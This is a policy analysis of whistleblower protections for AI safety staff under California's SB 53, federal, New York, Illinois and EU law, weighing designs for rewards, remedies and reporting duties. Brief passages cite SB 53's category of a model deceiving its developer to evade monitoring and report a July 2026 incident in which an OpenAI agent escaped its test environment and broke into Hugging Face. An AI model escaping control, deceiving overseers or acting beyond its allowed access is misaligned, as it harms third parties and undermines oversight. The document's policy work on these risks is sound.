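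### If the company fired the evaluator

Suppose the company publishes the false test result and fires the evaluator the next day, 11 days after she told her manager about the error. The company says her testing was careless.

Under section 1102.5, the company could not defend itself by arguing that she was only doing her job. Her manager is a proper recipient for a report because he has authority over her. It also would not matter if he already knew about the error. Faegre Drinker's *California Supreme Court* describes the *Kolla's* decision, in which the court held that the statute protects a disclosure even if the recipient already knows of the unlawful conduct.

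She would need reasonable cause to believe that her information disclosed a violation of law. The report could violate SB 53's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the company hadn't published it when she spoke to her manager, so the company might argue that there was no violation to disclose yet. She could reply that the statute also bans retaliation against someone who the employer believes "may disclose" information, and that the violation had occurred by the time the company fired her. It's hard to predict which argument would succeed, so if she still had the job after publication, she would be safer repeating her objection in writing then.

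Her wording would matter too. "The numbers in section 4 look off" could be read as routine editing, but it would be much harder to read "This result is false, and publishing it would break SB 53" that way. If the company had used the result to win a federal contract, the second statement might also satisfy a court that requires clear notice under the False Claims Act.

She could also refuse to sign the draft. Section 1102.5 separately protects employees who refuse to take part in an activity that would result in a violation. But that provision doesn't mention reasonable belief, so she might have to be right about the law.

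The 11-day gap would help her show that the report contributed to her dismissal, especially if she had never objected to a release before. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her for careless testing anyway. That would be difficult if other evaluators reran the disputed test and got her result. The company might still win if they had documented serious errors in her other work for months.

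If she won, she could receive compensation and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, which the statute awards to the employee. That penalty is less than the median Anthropic engineer earns in a week, so she would depend mainly on compensation for lost pay and equity.

If an employee took test data to the California Attorney General, the company might accuse her of disclosing trade secrets, which are an exception to section 1102.5's protections. LawAI notes that a 2016 federal law protects people from liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law.

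An evaluator at an outside testing firm could also use section 1102.5 against her own employer. In *Killgore v. SpecPro* (2022), as described on LexBlog, a consultant on an independent environmental assessment for the US Army Reserve said his firm fired him after he raised concerns with his supervisor. According to the law firm LCW, the trial court rejected his claim because the supervisor, a private employee, had no power to correct the Army Reserve's conduct. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, so a report to a supervisor can be protected even when the suspected violation is the client's. A tester who tells her own boss that an AI company is misusing the firm's results would be in much the same position.

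In a state without a job-duties clause, the company could still argue that the evaluator's warning was just part of her work. The outcome could depend on whether the state's courts had accepted that argument before.

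## Which safety staff the new AI whistleblower laws protect

California's SB 53, whose whistleblower provisions took effect in January 2026, gives special protection only to *covered employees*, those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across the same danger doesn't get this protection. The reward programmes take the opposite approach. The SEC's rule, for example, may deny an evaluator an award because finding problems is her job.

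California's SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against a covered employee for reporting either a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law's safety rules, according to the text on FindLaw. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code already protects every employee in California who reports a violation of SB 53, so covered status matters mainly for reporting dangers that break no law.

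A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list has probably grown since. But companies often keep their computing figures secret, so employees may not know whether the law applies to their employer.

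### Who counts as a covered employee

The answer depends on what a critical safety incident is. The definitions, also on FindLaw, list four:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this leads to death, injury or loss of property.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers injury.
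- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

The definition could include only the safety team, or only those members who deal with catastrophic risks. A broader reading could include a large share of a company's staff, since anyone who works on information security helps to prevent unauthorised access. The Institute for Law & AI expects most people whose work relates to AI safety to qualify, but says the courts may have to decide.

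An evaluator who tests whether models help with biological weapons qualifies under either reading, but a colleague who measures political bias may not, because a biased answer isn't a critical safety incident.

A security engineer who protects model weights qualifies on the broad reading. But SB 53 protects her for reporting a security lapse only if she has reasonable cause to believe that the lapse created a catastrophic risk, for example because thieves could use the model to make a weapon.

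Suppose a product researcher is studying how customers use a coding assistant and notices it giving detailed instructions for a nerve agent. He probably doesn't qualify for protection under SB 53. If he thinks the company has broken a law, section 1102.5 protects his report. Otherwise, he could tell an evaluator, who would be protected if she reported the danger, but SB 53 would not protect him for telling her.

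SB 53 protects only employees, but Ganz and Koch write in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI — but asks a lot in return* that a good lawyer could argue that it covers some contractors. The argument has merit because, for most purposes of California's Labor Code, a worker is an employee unless the company proves, among other things, that the work falls outside its usual business. A red-teamer who has worked full-time at an AI company for two years would have a decent case, and a stronger one than someone who came in for a three-week test.

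Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through a notice in the workplace or in writing once a year. A company that sends individual notices has to decide whom it regards as covered, so a notice would be useful evidence in a dispute and is worth keeping. Employees who haven't received one may still qualify.

Unlike section 1102.5, SB 53's whistleblower protection has no clause on reports that employees make as part of their job. But a company could hardly argue that the law excludes such reports, since it covers only people whose job is to deal with these risks.

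### More than 50 people or $1 billion

The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, so it has to meet SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
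- evade the control of its developer or user.

The risk an employee reports must be "foreseeable and material", but it doesn't have to be likely. A small chance of a very large disaster might therefore be enough, though the law doesn't define how small. The Institute for Law & AI worries that people won't report if they have to estimate casualties first, especially from a technology with so little history.

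SB 53 requires large developers to set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. If the test run by the evaluator in the running example shows that the model crosses one of them, the company's own framework supports her belief that the danger is catastrophic. She can also report the danger itself before the company publishes its false report.

Other serious warnings fall outside the definition. It excludes risks from information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, so a tester should compare the model's answers with what someone could learn without it. A monitoring analyst who sees criminals directing a model to attack hospitals can't use the cyberattack clause, however large the attack, because humans are in charge of it. Hundreds of deaths might not count if they came from separate incidents. The definition also excludes risks from lawful federal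 activity, which rules out many warnings about military uses.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face shows how hard the threshold could be to apply. The OpenAI agent's escape and break-in are kinds of conduct that SB 53 lists. But an employee who warned beforehand that the environment wasn't secure would also have needed reasonable cause to expect more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A possible break-in at another technology company might not have looked that serious.

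### Where a covered employee can report

A covered employee can report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The law doesn't define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI thinks members of Congress may not count. Journalists are not on the list. Neither is the state's Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their incident reports there, so an employee would be better off reporting to the Attorney General.

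The Attorney General may not be able to do much about it, because he has no clear mandate to intervene when a company hasn't broken the law. Ganz and Koch cite an AIWI survey in which every respondent from a frontier company had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but they don't give the number of respondents. The Attorney General's office has since said it is hiring an AI expert.

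Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must send the person monthly updates on its investigation and what it has done, so it needs a way to reply to someone it can't identify. OpenAI doesn't promise these updates for safety concerns in its policy. At least once a quarter, the company must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any accused in the report.

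An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she sincerely reports a danger on weak evidence and her manager works out who she is, she may have no claim, even though she used the channel correctly. SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report, and if only covered employees can use the channel, there are fewer people to suspect.

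### Keeping the job during the case

SB 53 uses the same two-step test as section 1102.5 to decide whether a company retaliated. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees. She can also ask for an injunction while the case continues. The court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the whistleblower section, and it must consider whether her treatment would frighten her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the injunction.

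If the order keeps her in her job, it could be worth more to her than compensation several years later. Her equity would probably keep vesting, and if she is on a work visa, she might not have to leave the country.

The newsletter Out of Control's *More on SB 53* criticises this injunction as a "layoff shield". It argues that a covered employee who expects to lose her job could file a whistleblower claim and put the decision on hold for months. The criticism has some merit, because reasonable cause is a low standard. But she would have to show reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, and a vague worry about a model wouldn't be enough. The injunction also can't stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct. California already offered similar injunctions to employees in every industry who report violations of law.

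It is unclear whether employees covered by California's law can get damages. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) advises employers that covered employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* argues that the law lacks compensatory and punitive damages and will lead to litigation over what employees can recover. The law's whistleblower section provides for injunctions and legal fees but does not list damages, though it preserves remedies under other state laws.

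An employee who reported a violation of the law can avoid this problem by also suing under section 1102.5. That claim isn't available to an employee who reported a danger that broke no law, even though SB 53 was supposed to help her. She could probably still seek damages for wrongful dismissal by arguing that SB 53 establishes a public policy against firing her.

### How the California law became narrower

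Early drafts of SB 53 protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced that list with the present definition. Ganz and Koch say that legislators also cut protection for outside evaluators at the last minute. When the Public Press asked the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to explain the late changes, he said he couldn't recall the details.

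The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports technology whistleblowers, had backed an early draft but called the narrower definition "concerning". The experts the governor had consulted had recommended protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the result as a balance. He said that AI companies worried about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that protecting more people could lead to more abuse of the law. Another possible argument for the limit is that staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents are the best placed to judge a risk, so their reports should be better informed.

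SB 53 protects only reports to the authorities and within the company, not public disclosures, which weakens the trade secrets argument for excluding contractors. They could have reported the same way without exposing anything to competitors. Covering them would have given the Attorney General more weak reports to sort through, but that seems a minor drawback.

A covered employee can report a danger before anyone gets hurt, so the San Francisco Public Press goes too far when it suggests that employees generally have no protection until harm has occurred. Three of the four critical safety incidents do require harm, but that list only determines who is a covered employee. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said a whistleblower would need a "crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause. Reasonable cause is a much lower standard than proof, but an employee deciding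 whether to report may not find the difference very reassuring.

### The federal bill

As introduced, the U.S. Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover far more people, because it protects current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. The product researcher with the nerve agent instructions would therefore have the same rights as an evaluator. The bill also covers employers other than AI companies, so a hospital could break the law by firing a nurse for reporting a dangerous diagnostic system.

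The bill protects reports of three things:

- a violation of federal law in connection with AI;
- a failure to "appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security;
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire state-of-the-art AI technology.

A reasonable belief is enough. There is no minimum number of deaths, and the security engineer wouldn't have to connect a lapse with a weapon. Employees could report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, their supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem.

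The bill doesn't address duty speech, meaning reports that employees make as part of their jobs. Its wording on internal reports resembles that of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, under which tribunals have mostly protected such speech, so evaluators would probably be protected too. If the bill explicitly covered reports made as part of the job, evaluators wouldn't have to argue that it does.

Under the bill, an employee would first complain to the Labor Department. She would have only 90 days to do so, because the bill uses the procedure for airline whistleblowers. If the department hadn't made a final decision within 180 days, she could take the case to federal court and have a jury. The six-year time limit that Legal 500 highlights applies to court actions, so someone who relied on it might lose her claim before she could get to court.

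An employee who won a retaliation case would get her job back, compensation and twice her lost pay, with interest. The bill offers no reward for reporting itself. Double back pay goes only to people who have lost pay through retaliation.

The value of doubling back pay depends on whether back pay includes equity. An engineer with Anthropic's median compensation would lose about $278,500 over six months out of work, of which roughly $120,000 to $156,000 would be cash. If a court doubled only the cash, she would get about $240,000 to $312,000, which might only cover her original loss. If it doubled the equity too, she would get about $557,000.

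### What counts as an appropriate response

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) write in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the words "appropriately respond" will probably weaken early claims under the bill. Other federal whistleblower laws don't use these words. An employee would have to address both whether there was a danger and whether the company had handled it badly. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, so a company could point to almost any step it had taken as one.

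The wording could cause the most trouble for someone reporting a danger for the first time. When the evaluator first tells her manager about the test result, the company hasn't had a chance to respond. If it fired her that afternoon, it could argue that she had reported only a danger, not a failure to respond to it. Once the manager refuses to correct the result, she can report that failure and would be wise to raise the matter again.

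Gitau and colleagues would delete the wording. It discourages people from giving outsiders sensitive information about a danger that their company is already handling properly, but it prevents little harm because the bill protects only reports made within the company or to the authorities.

They also want the bill to cover violations of state AI laws. The clearest violation in the evaluator's case would be of SB 53, which the federal bill ignores. Their other proposals in July 2026 include:

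- protection for people who help someone else report, or who refuse an order that they reasonably believe would break federal law or a state AI law;
- an explicit right to recover lost equity, and protection against retaliation through a worker's visa;
- injunctions on a finding of reasonable cause, as in California;
- protection for public disclosure when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent;
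- civil penalties of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for each act of retaliation, and criminal penalties for individuals who retaliate deliberately.

For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the largest civil penalty would be $50 million. California's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The original bill already covered contractors, although Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment added them.

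In September, Grassley tried and failed to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which would have avoided a recorded vote. A single senator can block such a request, so the failure is weak evidence of how many support the bill. As of early November, Congress had passed neither version.

A wider House package could also narrow the gap on state laws. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the package's safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still awaiting a hearing in mid-September. The office of one of the package's authors says the package would turn the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law. Reports that a company had broken those rules would then concern federal violations, which Grassley's bill covers.

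### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act relies on the state's existing whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law. Section 740 protects current and former employees and individual contractors who report violations of law or anything they reasonably believe poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A serious danger to one person can be enough. The law applies whether or not the report falls within the employee's job duties.

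Before going to a public body, an employee must normally make a good-faith effort to tell her supervisor and give the employer a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in some cases, including when the public faces serious and imminent danger or she reasonably expects physical harm. She may win back her job and lost pay, and the court can add punitive damages in severe cases.

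In September 2026 New York's Attorney General invited AI workers to send her reports, but the invitation doesn't extend section 740 to people who work outside New York. A covered employee in California who warned her about a danger that breaks no law might have no protection, because the only government recipients SB 53 lists are California's Attorney General and federal authorities.

Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who report in good faith, to the government or a supervisor, violations or substantial and specific dangers to employees, public health or safety. SB 315 adds to the violations they can report, but they can also report a sufficiently serious danger that breaks no law. Unlike California, neither Illinois nor New York requires an employee to be responsible for catastrophic risk. An evaluator in Chicago or New York therefore has broader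 protection for warning about lawful dangers than one in San Francisco, where far more evaluators work.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, self-employed contractors, shareholders, board members, job applicants and people who work for a company's contractors or suppliers. It also protects a whistleblower's colleagues and relatives who could face retaliation. Protecting relatives would matter in San Francisco, where both members of a couple often work in AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

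The Directive protects reports of breaches, including breaches that haven't happened yet but are very likely to, but not reports of dangers that involve no breach. This leaves a smaller gap than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires companies with the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that finds a grave danger and does nothing may well be in breach.

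A whistleblower can report to her employer or go straight to the authorities. The AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the European Commission, opened its own channel in November 2025, and a report to it qualifies for protection like a report to a national authority. She can go public if earlier reports have not led to appropriate action in time, or if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent danger. If she then suffers a detriment at work, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to justify what it did. National laws set the compensation.

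Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders could take their concerns to the AI Office if no American authority has the expertise to deal with them. That would be risky for someone employed in California. A European court probably wouldn't protect her job, and SB 53 doesn't include the AI Office among the authorities she can report to. Section 1102.5 might protect her if she reported a violation of American law, since the section refers to government agencies in general. Otherwise, her main protection would be anonymity.

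### Outside and embedded evaluators

An outside evaluator can face retaliation from two companies. Her own employer may fire her, perhaps to keep a client, or the AI company may end its contract with her employer or cut off the employer's access to the model. American whistleblower laws mostly address firing.

In California, section 1102.5 can protect an employee of a testing firm against her own employer if she reports a client's violation. SB 53 probably gives her no further protection. She could claim to be a covered employee, since the law's definition doesn't specify the employer. But a court would be unlikely to agree, because the ban on retaliation applies only to frontier developers and legislators had removed the protection for outside evaluators.

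Ganz and Koch warn that confidentiality agreements can also stop evaluators from taking a concern to the company's board, a regulator or the public. The 2016 trade secrets law gives some protection to an individual who reports a suspected violation of the law in confidence to a government official, but it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would treat evaluators differently depending on who pays them. If an AI company ended a freelance red-teamer's contract because she had gone to a regulator, that would be retaliation. If she worked for a testing firm, the bill would protect her against the firm, but the AI company would not be her employer. Many evaluators work for organisations that receive access to a model but no payment. Because the bill protects individuals, such an organisation would have no claim if it lost that access.

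Gitau and colleagues would extend the bill to any person or organisation with access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also apply the ban on retaliation to any company that can influence the evaluator's work under a contract, whether or not it pays her.

Supporters of the proposal point to the history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under it, many because the employee worked for a public company's private subsidiary. Senator Grassley and one other senator objected. Congress added subsidiaries in 2010, and in *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014) the Supreme Court held that the Act also protects employees of a public company's contractors. This history supports the part of the proposal that would protect contractors' employees. But the employees in *Lawson* were suing their own employers, so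 the case doesn't establish that a client commits retaliation by dropping a contractor.

The New York and Illinois laws have a different gap. They refer to the practices "of the employer", so they may not protect a tester at an outside firm who reports an AI company's dangerous model. This could affect the auditors whom Illinois will require large developers to hire from 2028. If an auditor's firm lost its contract after a critical report, the auditor would also struggle to prove that the report was the reason, since the developer could say that it preferred another firm for the following year.

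The EU Directive is the clearest on this point. It lists early termination of a contract for goods or services as a form of retaliation, and it protects organisations connected with the whistleblower through her work. If an AI company cancelled a firm's contract because one of the firm's evaluators had reported a breach, both the evaluator and the firm could have a claim, at least where an EU country's law applied. The firm would have a weaker case if the company declined to renew the contract.

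In September 2026 Anthropic committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match this. Working in the company's office would not make an evaluator its employee. She could argue that she was one under California law if the company directed her daily work, but taking such direction would make her less independent. If she stays on her own organisation's payroll and sets her own tests, as she should, her protection against the AI company would depend largely on the contract between the two organisations.

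| Law | Whom it covers | What they can report | Where they can report | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | California's Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with authority to act; an anonymous channel at large developers | Injunction and legal fees; damages uncertain |
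| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Violations of federal law; failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors, colleagues with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation and legal fees |
| New York Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees and individual contractors | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | Supervisors, then usually public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay and sometimes punitive damages |
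| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Violations of law; substantial and specific danger | Government bodies and supervisors | Reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, contractors, staff of contractors and suppliers, and others with a work connection | Actual or very likely breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities, the AI Office; the public in limited cases | Depends on national law; the employer must justify its action |

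## Ways to cover safety staff, compared on one case

Suppose the evaluator in the running example told her manager about the misreported test on day 1, and he declined to correct the draft. The company will release the model on day 11. Lawmakers could pay her for reporting, reduce what she stands to lose, or make reporting a legal duty.

If a new AI whistleblower programme paid 30% of a $10 million penalty and she had a 10% chance of collecting that share, her expected reward would be $300,000. Her expected loss would be $139,250, based on the one-in-four chance of losing a year's pay used earlier. If the company corrected the draft in time, she would collect nothing unless the programme paid a fixed sum for a verified warning.

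### Full eligibility

With full eligibility, she could go to the government on day 1 and keep her claim to the whole reward. As introduced in February 2026, the California privacy bill AB 2021 took roughly this approach. It would pay whistleblowers 15–33% of the money collected, but only if they had a lawyer. National Law Review's *The Future of Privacy Enforcement?* (2026) objects that staff could report a company that was still working to comply, and that even employees directly responsible for compliance could arguably claim the reward.

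That objection is reasonable when an employee has told nobody at the company. It is weak in the evaluator's case because her manager already knows about the error and has refused to fix it. The company could also still correct the draft before day 11, and would have more reason to once a regulator knew.

An employee could abuse full eligibility by going straight to the government, or by staying silent until the error was published and became a violation. The programme could require an internal report first, as the car-safety programme usually does, and refuse to pay anyone who had deliberately let a false statement be published.

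### Exclusion with exceptions, or a 120-day wait

The SEC's design would exclude her unless she met one of its exceptions, and FinCEN's would make her wait 120 days with no exceptions. She couldn't use the SEC's exceptions to claim sooner, because the injury exception doesn't cover danger to life, her main concern, and nobody has destroyed evidence. Under either design, she could first claim a reward around day 121, which is 110 days after the release.

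Under either design, she can report on day 1, but she would give up an expected $300,000 by doing so. If she can't afford that, the government hears from her almost four months too late to influence the release.

The delay does more harm if the company has published the model's weights, because nobody can recall the copies. If customers use the model through the company's own servers, the company can still restrict or withdraw it on day 60.

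The company has 120 days to deal with the problem, but only action in the first ten could prevent a dangerous release. It could abuse the time by opening a slow inquiry and collecting complaints about the evaluator's work. If it then disclosed the error itself on day 120, she would have little new to report. Under FinCEN's version, the wait runs from the day the employee obtained the information, so she could abuse it by telling nobody and waiting.

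### A wait that ends before release

Lawmakers could instead link the wait to the release date, which none of the American programmes compared earlier does. One version would make her wait for half the time left before release, up to 120 days:

w = min(120, d/2)

where d is the number of days between her internal report and the planned release, and w is the wait in days. With ten days left, she would wait five. She could go to the government on day 6, which would leave it five days to act. With 60 days left she would wait 30, and with 240 or more she would wait the full 120.

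Five days is probably long enough for the company to rerun one disputed test and correct a report, but not to find out who knew what. That investigation can continue after the government has heard from her.

The company controls the release date, so it could announce a distant one to lengthen the wait and then release early. The wait should end at once if the company brings the release forward. It should also end at once if a senior officer rejects the finding in writing. Employees could deliberately hold a finding until the day before release, leaving the company only half a day to respond. Requiring them to report internally within three working days of confirming a result would limit this.

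Release may also be the wrong event to count down to, since the OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. A better rule would count down to the first event that exposes outsiders to the danger, including internal use or a test from which the model might reach the internet.

### An exception for danger to life

A programme could also waive the wait when an employee reasonably believes that people may die or be seriously injured. If the evaluator was testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, she could report on day 1 and still be eligible for the full reward.

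Much would depend on the wording. California already requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. "Imminent" suits an incident that has already begun, but it might not cover the evaluator, because making a pathogen with the model's help could take months. A better test would be whether waiting would make the harm substantially harder to prevent, as it usually would if the company planned to publish the weights.

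She would also need to know before reporting whether the exception covered her. The SEC decides this when it rules on a claim, often years after the report. Lawmakers could let the advice body that Beri and Baker propose give binding rulings on eligibility within two working days, based on a description that left out the technical details.

Companies would object that evaluators routinely look for lethal capabilities, so the exception would cover most of what they report. This is partly true, but a delay is hardest to justify for those reports. Some employees would exaggerate a minor error to avoid the wait, but the body that can approve requests in two days could refuse theirs just as quickly.

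### A smaller share for assigned work

Under Beri and Baker's suggestion of a smaller reward for auditors, the evaluator could report on day 1 for, say, half the usual share. Her expected reward would be $150,000, barely more than her expected loss. If the penalty were $1 million, as under SB 53, her expected reward would be only $15,000. A reduced share would therefore outweigh her expected loss only where penalties are large.

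Her assigned work is also hard to define. The company assigned her the test, but perhaps not the job of checking what it publishes about the test. A company could abuse the rule by putting "report any safety concern" in every job description, which would halve everyone's reward. Employees could get around the rule by passing their findings to a colleague who qualified for the full share.

Lawmakers could avoid some of this by restoring the full share once a manager rejects the finding, since her salary doesn't cover taking it to a higher authority.

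### Compensation for lost equity

The remaining designs pay nothing for a report. She could use any of them on day 1, but only if the law also protected the report.

Sayidali and colleagues estimate that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity when he left OpenAI. They propose adding one sentence to the federal bills that expressly defines taking back equity as retaliation. Without it, they warn, a court might find the value of private company shares too speculative to award.

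If the evaluator could count on recovering her equity, her expected loss would fall from $139,250 to about $60,000–$78,000, based on the Anthropic pay figures. That reduction is larger than her expected reward from a $1 million penalty.

The law should cover exclusion from tender offers as well as clawbacks. Employees of private companies often depend on these offers, which the company organises so that staff can sell some of their shares. A company could leave a whistleblower's shares untouched but not invite her to sell any. The law could also let a court order the company to give her the shares she would have earned, so that nobody had to guess their value.

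The company could still fix everything itself, since this design only affects how it treats her. The main risk of abuse is that an employee who expects to lose her job shortly before a large block of shares vests might file a weak report first. She would still have to show that the report contributed to her dismissal.

### Interim reinstatement

Equity compensation may arrive years later, but interim reinstatement would return the evaluator to her job while the case continued. SB 53 already lets covered employees in California ask for this. The federal bill would use the airline whistleblower procedure, which lets the Labor Department order reinstatement before any hearing if it finds reasonable cause. However, the department's investigations often take months, and judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce such early orders under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

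Reinstatement can't help her before day 11 if the company hasn't yet fired her. Even if it later reinstated her, the company might put her on paid leave and cut off her access to its models, so she would keep her salary but couldn't see whether the problem had been fixed. Companies have a reasonable interest in keeping a distrusted employee away from model weights. A court could balance that interest against hers by returning her to evaluation work with access only to the systems she needs for it.

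To discourage reports filed only to delay a dismissal, a court could ask early on whether anyone else had reproduced the evaluator's result.

### Legal defence funds

A legal defence fund could help her on day 1, before she had written to anyone outside the company. A lawyer could tell her which recipients the law protects, how to word the report and whether her confidentiality agreement is enforceable. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, that sweeping agreements discourage reports even when unenforceable, because employees don't know they can't be enforced.

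AIWI already offers grants of this kind. According to Ganz and Koch, it also runs Third Opinion, a service that lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. The evaluator could use it to check whether she had interpreted the test correctly.

Fear of legal consequences held back at least 17% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's 30 cases, and the evidence was unclear for another 43%. A fund lowers the cost of a lawsuit, but it doesn't replace her salary. It might also prefer dramatic cases that attract donors. A fund could pay for a first consultation without judging the merits, and pay for a lawsuit only after a lawyer had reviewed the evidence. This would help people early without financing every weak claim. It would need no change in the law, and the company could keep correcting its report in the meantime.

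### Temporary visa relief

Gitau and colleagues' proposed ban on retaliation through immigration status would stop a manager from threatening to withdraw the evaluator's visa sponsorship. But if the company fired her, she would still have only the usual 60 days to find a new sponsor. The temporary permission to stay that Ganz and Koch propose would deal with that.

Under existing immigration law, H-1B workers who complain of retaliation for reporting breaches of the visa programme's rules may be able to stay in the United States and look for other work. Congress could extend this to people who report AI dangers. Beri and Baker also suggest S visas, which are for informants. A law enforcement agency has to request an S visa, and the category mainly covers crime and terrorism, so it would suit someone abroad who knew about chip smuggling better than it would suit the evaluator.

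A worker whose visa was about to expire might file a report just to stay longer. This would be less attractive if permission to stay lasted only while the case was active and depended on a quick check for reasonable cause.

### A route to the board

A route to the company's board helps the company fix the report before release more directly than any of the designs so far. Ganz and Koch recommend an anonymous channel independent of executives and the legal team, ideally governed by the board, and an option to report to the board directly.

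SB 53's quarterly reports to directors would be too slow here, because the board might hear about the false result more than two months after the release. A useful rule would give a director outside management notice, within 24 hours, of any claim that a safety report is false. That director would need the power to postpone the release and a budget for an outside evaluator to rerun the test.

No trade secret would have to leave the company except under its contract with the outside evaluator. The staff evaluator would gain no money and might still anger her manager, so the route would need a ban on retaliation. Staff who lost an ordinary technical argument could abuse the route to get a second hearing, but limiting the 24-hour rule to false statements and crossed thresholds would keep out most such complaints.

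A board may also side with management, since directors often own shares and want the release to go ahead. In Beri and Baker's cases, half of the whistleblowers reported internally first, but at least 83% eventually reported externally. Reporting to the board is therefore a good first step, but staff shouldn't have to do it before going to the government when time is short.

### An auditor's duty to go over management's head

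Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act replaces the auditor's choice with a duty. It applies to the outside accounting firm that audits a listed company, and it works in stages:

1. If the firm finds information suggesting an illegal act, it must determine whether such an act is likely to have occurred.
2. If so, it must tell management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee or board knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential.
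3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, management and the board fail to take timely and appropriate action, and the firm expects this to affect its audit opinion or make it resign, the firm must report its conclusions directly to the board.
4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send the firm a copy of the notice.
5. If the copy doesn't arrive, the firm must resign or send its report to the SEC within another business day. If it resigns, it must still send the report.

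Investors can't sue the firm over what it states in that report to the SEC.

Applied to AI, the duty would fall on an outside evaluation firm, not the employee in the example, so she would have to get her result to that firm. If the firm confirmed it by day 5 and the board did nothing by day 7, the government could know by about day 9. By then, the company would have had two chances to correct the draft.

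A law for AI would have to replace the effect on the accounts with a material error in a safety report or a crossed danger threshold. It would also have to give the firm access to raw test results, protect it from lawsuits and from losing its contract, and name a recipient.

The weakness is that the company pays the firm, so a firm that wants to keep its client has reason to decide that management's response was good enough. The GAO counted only 29 reports to the SEC under Section 10A between 1996 and May 2003, a period that included the Enron and WorldCom scandals. The small number suggests that auditors rarely reach the last stage, but it doesn't prove that the duty failed, because some companies probably corrected problems to avoid a report.

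### The banks' duty to report suspicions

Banks must file a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN when they know or suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves certain crimes. An employee or a monitoring system flags the transaction, the compliance team investigates, and the bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the facts. If it can't identify a suspect, it has up to 30 more days. If the matter is urgent, it must also telephone law enforcement immediately. Federal law protects the bank and its staff from lawsuits over the report and forbids them to tell the customer about it.

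This would suit the analyst who monitors customers better than it would suit the evaluator. A company that saw a customer trying to build a weapon with its model could report him without fear of a lawsuit, and the analyst wouldn't have to act against her employer.

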